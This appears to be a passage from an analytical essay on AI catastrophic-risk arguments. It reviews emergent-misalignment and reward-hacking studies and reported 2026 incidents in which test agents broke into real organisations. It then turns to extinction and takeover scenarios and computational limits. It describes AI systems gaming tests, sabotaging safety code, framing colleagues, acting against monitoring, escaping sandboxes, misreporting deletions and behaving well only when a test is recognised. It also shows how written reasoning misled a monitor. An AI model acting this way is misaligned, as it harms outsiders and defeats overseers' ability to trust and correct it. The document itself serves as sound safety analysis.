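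Models did not show this broad misalignment when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same flawed code but the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seemed to matter that the assistant was harming users without their knowledge.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several other models on about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. The models then cheated at new tasks. GPT-4.1 also talked about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, but not every model showed this kind of misalignment.

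In both studies, the models imitated misconduct that the researchers had written for them. A model in commercial training is more likely to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, because cheating earns reward.

### Anthropic's programming tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on programming tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning, choosing ones it could pass without solving the problem. They described the possible cheats to the model through hints in its instructions or by adding synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, to its earlier training.

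Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse things in tests unrelated to the exercises. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. In 12 per cent of trials on one test, it tried to weaken code meant to help researchers detect misbehaviour.

Ordinary safety training on conversations removed the misalignment in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. The second result matters more for Reach, because an agent can do things as well as say them.

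Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has begun to use this method in training its commercial models.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders cannot train Anthropic's models or use its programming tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rebuilt the experiment with competition programming problems and four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. In some runs, the instructions hinted at the cheats but asked the model not to use them. Other runs used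 about 70,000 synthetic documents and no hints.

The table shows some of the more misaligned runs. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for misconduct, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. In another, the model can act to stop the firm from installing a system to monitor the model. The average covers these two tests and four others.

| Model | Source of the cheats | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Acted against monitoring |
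|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Hints | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Hints | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Hints | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the highest average, nearly 11 of its 12.8 points, comes from the test on framing a colleague. The other five tests average only 2.4 per cent.

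As a baseline, Golechha and colleagues gave models the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. In the runs with documents, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its baseline. The result for Olmo 7B was less certain because its baseline had also become more misaligned. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from documents alone. With both documents and hints, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but was less misaligned than its baseline.

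A second replication came closer to Anthropic's result. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so that an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat and did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the instructions permitted cheating, the models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to.

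Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving models permission to cheat. Their models may have differed in some relevant way, but the wider effect was also smaller to begin with. Even a large proportional reduction is hard to detect when the effect is only a few percentage points.

Low rates are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless statements of preference gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time when the preferences were aesthetic and 4.5 per cent when they were scatological. An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code produced only 4.0 per cent. The models in the table gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions 1.2 to 3.5 per cent of the time, and any unusual training might cause rates like these. The results for framing a colleague are much harder to dismiss this way. *Not All Misalignment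 Is Alike* (2026) adds that rates depend on the questions, judge and threshold, so comparing figures from different studies can mislead.

### Reinforcement learning and instrumental goals

Instrumental convergence suggests that reinforcement learning may make a model more inclined to avoid shutdown, gather resources or deceive its supervisors. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on successive saved versions of Olmo 3 7B. The model's developers had trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

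Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and a user asks whether it would consider subtle ways of managing them. A second language model judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
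| After preference training | 29 of 76 (38.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 (46.1%) |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |

The final model gave fewer instrumental responses than either the version that had finished preference training or the version that had seen only example answers. In a larger Olmo model, which the researchers tested only before preference training and at the end, the share of instrumental responses fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. So reinforcement learning does not steadily increase this behaviour.

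This is still weak evidence that reinforcement learning is safer than preference training, because the researchers applied it to a model that preference training had already changed. The judging was also uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of the final model's responses but only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (fragments of words), so if later training made the model reason for longer, some responses may have ended before it reached a plan.

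The type of task probably matters more than the method. Gathering resources or deceiving people does little to help a model solve an equation. Golechha and colleagues used the same family of models, but their tasks rewarded cheating, and some models became more misaligned. The two studies used different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### A general goal or a familiar character

One reading of these experiments is that pressure to score well gives a model general goals, such as getting a high score by any means, which it then pursues wherever it can. If so, the problem should get worse with more pressure and more capable models.

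Language models learn from human text to write as many kinds of people, which suggests another explanation. Training that rewards treacherous code may strengthen a treacherous character the language model already knows, along with that character's other habits. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) calls this the persona selection model and notes that this theory does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be, or whether it will explain everything the system does.

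*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports direct evidence for such characters. The researchers used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns, called features, and looked for those that became more active after GPT-4o had learned to give bad advice. The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

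*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four openly available models. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. However, the effect of the training text depended on its structure or machine-written phrasing as well as its meaning.

The effect of giving permission is stronger evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, the model could earn reward by the same cheating with or without permission. If pressure for reward were enough to create a general goal, one sentence of permission should make little difference. Permission should matter if the model is learning what sort of assistant it is, because cheating with permission does not imply bad character. Betley and colleagues' comparison between secretly flawed code and flawed code requested for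 a class fits this explanation.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with reward hacking fits the villainous-character explanation less well. They studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of its programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, where a villainous character should have been obvious. But it was more likely than an honest version to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that reduced efficiency. This looks more like a habit of appearing successful than like villainy, and such a habit is closer to a general goal.

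Other explanations do not involve a goal or a single character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more extreme and less consistent answers when answering questionnaires in character. Harmful training may therefore damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a proposal that strengthening one feature in a network during training also strengthens nearby features.

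The evidence favours the character reading for the wild answers models gave after training on bad code and bad advice. The evidence is more evenly balanced for reward hacking, where a habit of faking success explains some results better. None of these experiments shows a model keeping one long-term goal across different situations, as Carlsmith's schemer would have to do.

The behaviour could still be harmful even if the model is only playing a character. Fiction contains many machines that seize power, and an agent imitating one could do real damage if it had access to real tools. However, developers might be able to prevent this with little effort by controlling which character the model adopts.

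### Misalignment that returns on cue

Some early results suggested that misalignment would be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first got an even better result with Qwen2.5-14B. After bad financial advice had misaligned the model, about 40 examples of good advice corrected it, and it then seemed to resist being misaligned again. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the resistance disappeared.

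Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies hide misalignment without removing it. They asked the models ordinary questions, then changed the wording or format to resemble the harmful part of the training.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
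| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Insecure code for legitimate teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

A developer who asked only ordinary questions would have passed all four models. Finding the cue is easy for someone who knows which training examples were harmful, but a developer may not know that any were. The result in the third row is more encouraging, because ordinary training after the insecure code left very little misalignment even with the cue.

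An instruction that permits bad behaviour during training can later trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made such answers acceptable. When they repeated the instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6 per cent of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In some of their other experiments, harmless instructions that resembled the original had a similar effect.

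This offers another explanation for Anthropic's result. Permission may partly teach a model to misbehave only when it has permission. But Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, both of which reduced the problem in most of Dubiński and colleagues' tests. Those tests did not include reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much misalignment remained hidden in Anthropic's model.

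Changing a model's beliefs about cheating before it learns to cheat is harder still. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but these statements did not predict how learning to cheat would affect it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

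### Agents with goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that the way people build agents from language models makes a catastrophe less likely. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to make and carry out plans. Its goals are sentences that people can write and read. It acts much as if it had ordinary beliefs and desires, so people can predict what it will do.

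Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that this helps with three problems. People can state a goal in words instead of reducing it to a numerical reward, which might omit something important. The agent does not have to infer its goal from rewards, unlike the program that learned to run right and ignored the coin. People can also read the agent's plans, whereas a network's weights mean little to them. Of the six premises, this argument mainly challenges Mismatch, but it also bears on Success, because readable plans would help people stop a dangerous agent.

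The argument is strongest if the language model only carries out the written goal, but heavy reinforcement learning can give the model tendencies that nobody wrote down. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* makes a related case. Its author hoped that laboratories would stick to training models on language, with only light further training to make them helpful and safe, and saw using reinforcement learning to increase their abilities as a step in the wrong direction.

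The cheating experiments partly support this reply. Anthropic's model tried to weaken safety research without having that as a written goal. Readable plans are also less useful if they do not match what the agent does. Golechha and colleagues found that a setting which kept Olmo 32B closer to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning made such mismatches more common. The model would write an honest attempt at the problem and then submit a cheat.

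But reinforcement learning does not always have these effects, as Olmo's falling rate of instrumental responses shows. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* ranked training on real-world tasks as far more dangerous than training on hard mathematics, and ranked plain language modelling as less dangerous than either. On that view, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument loses most of its force for agents that developers reward for real-world results, especially when undetected cheating produces those results.

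## Observed incidents and cheating rates in frontier AI systems

During 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. These incidents are the most direct evidence so far for Reach, since their targets were real, unlike those in tests where an agent frames a colleague in a simulated workplace.

### Security tests that reached real companies

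In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

The most worrying behaviour came from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it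 tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later decided that it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

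Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

Those reassuring findings cover only Anthropic's four cases. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. Agents coordinated with each other in an incident at OpenAI in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. Agents in that test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI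 models and data.

Ortutay also reports that in August Meta confirmed one of its models had hacked another company after a similar configuration error. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their first cases in July.

### Reckless work on a narrow task

In the experiments with confined search, the unexpected route raised the score at once. Mythos 5, by contrast, took many steps over many hours, most of which did not visibly bring it closer to the hidden text. This difference makes the incidents stronger evidence for Reach than anything from digital evolution. They also support Mismatch, since the testers wanted the models to solve the exercise without harming outsiders, and the models pursued the solution anyway.

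The evidence for Extremity is much thinner. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. But when that failed, it found a free alternative, and Anthropic saw no sign that it sought resources for anything except the exercise. A system seeking lasting power would have reason to keep gathering resources. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a machine-written summary of an OpenAI report, mentions a possible exception, in which a model covertly did worse on work presented as safety research, though a habit learned in training might explain this just as well as an aim of the model's own.

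The record on Success is mixed. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth, and that its newest monitors reliably catch such behaviour. However, one of its four cases dated from January, and nobody noticed it until August.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's work afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected readable plans to help people stop a dangerous agent, but here the readable text made the agent harder to detect.

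### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Incidents show that a behaviour can happen, but measuring its rate requires testing many models under the same conditions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in shared storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

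| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All these companies build their agents by rewarding results, so such a spread would be hard to explain if pressure to score well made cheating inevitable. Even two models from the same company, Google, differ by almost 55 percentage points.

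Anthropic's investigation suggests that one cause was too little training on tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by admitting that it cannot finish. When its researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more of these tasks, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released model, which did not have this extra training, scored about 4.1. Anthropic had tried an early version of such tasks but left them out, partly because employees found the model trained without them much more usable. It now calls this a mistake. The decision is a small, real example of the temptation in Carlsmith's argument to deploy a riskier system because the safer one is less useful.

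Training can also make attacks more likely. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of eight released Claude models attacked. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat, and it attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

Developers therefore seem able to reduce cheating a great deal, though the table doesn't show how they did it. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can do more of the work honestly. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5.

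Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent per task, an agent has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks. Agents that work together may not cheat independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents which rarely cheat alone usually cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. According to The Decoder, the UK institute has also warned that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable.

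### Why no model has a single cheating rate

Claude Opus 4.6 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. It did something severely harmful in 21 per cent of runs in Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 exercise, and it tried to leave a restricted environment in 56 per cent of runs in a test for that behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the same model tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early set of programming tasks. These tests count different kinds of misconduct, but any one of the four figures alone would give a very misleading idea of the model.

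Reported cheating rates also depend on how cheating is counted. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity problems, and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of the successful attempts where models were not told to avoid it. Two earlier audits reported cheating in 0.3 per cent of all records and 3.4 per cent of successes, so the three figures are not strictly comparable. NIST, the American standards agency, produced the 0.3 per cent figure and warned that its counts show what its tool detected, not how models behave in general. In Kouremetis's study, increasingly severe warnings against cheating lowered the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

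A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. If other models react as Fable 5.2 did, published rates will understate cheating in real work, and the gap will grow as models get better at recognising tests.

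Nobody knows which runs to count when calculating how often the break-ins occur. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs that belonged to its four incidents, or about one in 69 million, but most of those records had nothing to do with hacking. Its first search covered about 141,000 security tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or one in 23,500. The most relevant group is smaller still, and consists of runs in which a model had been told to attack something, had an accidental internet connection and had no easy way to finish. In Anthropic's later reconstruction of such a situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The rate would probably be lower in a fixed test, because an automated examiner was adjusting the scenario to provoke bad behaviour.

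In these cases, unlike in ordinary use, the companies had told the models to hack and had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Reports from ordinary users can't establish how common incidents are, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents, 121 of which an automatic classifier rated as severe. If 3,607 incidents occurred over a million sessions, the rate would be 0.36 per cent, but over a billion sessions it would be 0.00036 per cent.

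People also choose which incidents to publish. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the suspicion that such disclosures are partly marketing, since breaking into companies shows that a model is powerful. A company might also want to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Either motive would make the number of disclosures a poor guide to how often incidents happen.

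### What years of peaceful use can show

Barnett and colleagues think everyday use is strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Every day millions of people give AI systems tasks unlike anything in their training, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They argue that the theory would most naturally predict such plots. They also point out that the misconduct Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, is recognisably human and does not suggest alien drives. One reader of their essay replied that this is little comfort, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

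Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to discount the peaceful record. First, developers repeatedly train language models to sound friendly, so a friendly tone reveals little about what is behind it. Second, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. A safety method therefore has to work the first time it faces a system that could succeed.

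Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could make anyone a suspect. A co-worker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. That is right about co-workers, partly because people know a lot about what other people want, whereas what AI systems want is the point in dispute.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be harmless, reckless or patient. A reckless system would try to take power at once, and a patient one would try only when it could win. Years without an attempt would rule out a reckless system and raise the probability of a harmless one from a third to a half. The probability of a patient system would rise by the same amount, so peaceful use is not evidence against that danger.

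The incidents of 2026 count against the idea that the models involved were patiently hiding a plan until they could win. Mythos 5 spent hours attacking real systems for an exercise, in a record that its developers could read. A system with such a plan would have had every reason not to do this. Peaceful use cannot provide the same evidence, because a patient system would also behave well. However, Fable 5.2's reaction to a single line about testing suggests that later models may be better at choosing when to behave.

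Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between before and after. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar middle range, where people can see problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to dragons that grow up slowly but still kill their keepers once mature.

The 2026 results partly support the case for gradual correction. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively, far less often than Mythos 5 but more often than the older Opus 4.6. Attempts to leave a restricted environment fell further, to 15 per cent for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the danger in Mythos 5, and it made these measurements only after real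 organisations had been harmed. This kind of correction requires a failure that people notice and survive. None of the models in these incidents was anywhere near a position to take power, so their behaviour cannot establish what a system would do in that position.

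## From a misaligned system to the end of humanity

Nobody has built an AI system that could take power from humanity, so evidence about whether one would succeed has to come from scenario analysis. An analyst describes a route from a dangerous system to a disaster and asks what could block each step. This analysis can show that a route is physically possible or that it has a gap. It does not show how likely the route is, and an analyst who finds no route may have missed one.

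### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse. Extinction means that no humans are left. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may remain numerous and prosperous.

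Each outcome needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the harm would reach everyone, including people who live far from cities and depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, since even a collapse that lasts for centuries may end. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster. People and institutions might hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until nobody could take them back. It is hard to show that this loss of control would be permanent, because people constantly delegate decisions and usually keep the power to change the arrangement.

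Finality covers extinction and permanent loss of human control. The collapse of civilisation alone does not count, because the system that caused it might also stop working, leaving people poor but in charge of what remained.

Sienicki and Sienicki also split the probability of a permanent catastrophe into two parts:

risk = P(disaster) × P(no recovery, given the disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

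Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a civilisation-wide disaster, and a 5 per cent chance that humanity never recovers if it does. The risk from this route is 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that humanity gradually loses control without such a disaster, the total risk is 2.5 per cent, and an analyst who studies only disasters would miss most of it.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

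RAND, an American research organisation, studied the first outcome in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause that, not whether it would try.

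The team first considered nuclear war. They thought that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. That meteor is an extreme comparison, but *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that some past cataclysms might wipe out humanity if they happened today.

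The team did judge an engineered pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To reduce the survivors below that level, the AI would have to kill more than 99 per cent of them, and they would be the hardest people to reach. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening.

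The third case was climate change. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get them produced on a vast scale without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but is not an absurd possibility, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

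- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

The first requirement is the most doubtful. Bostrom's paperclip machine kills everyone without having that objective, because it uses the whole planet to make paperclips. However, a machine that does this must already control the planet. A less powerful system that was merely indifferent to people would have no obvious reason to pursue a few thousand of them in remote valleys. Extinction as a side effect therefore usually requires humans to lose control first.

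The fourth requirement protects people for now, because AI systems depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. According to a reply to the study, the full RAND report says the pandemic scenario would require widespread, generally capable robots. A system that understood its dependence would have reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them, but the protection may end at that point.

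### Taking control without killing everyone

That reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group. The group objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. This is a fair objection to any scenario analysis, since Capability is the premise that search will find plans people cannot foresee. But a plan nobody can describe is not evidence for Capability. Some of the obstacles RAND found, such as the number of warheads and the distances between human settlements, would hinder any planner, however clever.

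Its other objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. One commenter complained that this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. For Finality, though, the objection is strong, because humanity would still have lost control if 800,000 people survived under the permanent rule of an AI.

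The Dutch case also shows how much a conqueror needs. The German army was already in the country when Rotterdam burned, and Germany had soldiers and officials to run an occupation, but Allied forces still ended it five years later. An AI would need its own means of enforcing obedience, and it would have to leave no outside power able to reverse the result. Controlling the whole world would leave no such power, but that is a much larger task than making one country surrender.

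The distinction between extinction and loss of control also matters for policy. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make extinction harder whatever the AI's goals, but they would do much less to stop a system that took control with few deaths.

### No free lunch

Some sceptics think that mathematics itself rules out a search strong enough for any of this. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). For any two searches A and B,

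sum over all f of P(d | f, m, A) = sum over all f of P(d | f, m, B)

Here f is an objective, m is the number of different candidates a search has tried, and d is the list of their scores. The sums run over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. Averaged over these objectives, the probability of producing any given list of scores is the same for every search that never repeats a candidate, so none of them is better than another on average.

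Suppose there are three candidates, X, Y and Z, and each scores either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible objectives. One search always tries X and then Y. Another tries X, then Y if X scored 0 or Z if X scored 1. Each search finds a candidate that scores 1 under six of the eight objectives. The second search uses X's score to choose the next candidate, but this doesn't help, because that score gives no information about Y or Z.

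Real objectives have structure that nearly all the objectives in the theorem's average lack. For example, the delivery van's 3,628,800 routes connect eleven places, including the depot. If each road is equally long in both directions, 55 distances determine the length of every route. Measuring one route therefore reveals a lot about similar ones, which is why swapping two stops on a good route often gives another good route. Without such structure, an objective could be described only by listing the score of every route separately. Ashby relied on the same kind of structure in 1956 when he argued that his amplifier would not have to test every combination.

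The theorem does not rule out powerful AI any more than it rules out successful engineers, who also do no better than guesswork when averaged over all possible objectives. The argument for danger requires a system that outperforms people in the actual world. The theorem does establish that a search has to match the structure of its problem, and a system can learn that structure only from data.

### Problems that are hard to compute

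A more serious argument is that some problems take too long to solve even when they have structure. The usual example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

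The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(c × n) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Many other hardness results assumed it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes at most

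2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c is small enough to satisfy the hypothesis.

Anyone who had relied on the hypothesis to argue that planning must take exponential time lost that argument, but very little changed in practice. Szeider calculated from the algorithm's own settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it tries every possible solution unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

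Fortnow adds that the result does not help with the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n stops. For a van with 100 stops, that is again about 10³⁰ steps. The result also does not settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A few weeks earlier, in *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) had described an OpenAI release that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. None of those solutions helped resolve P versus NP, and the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems that people gave it.

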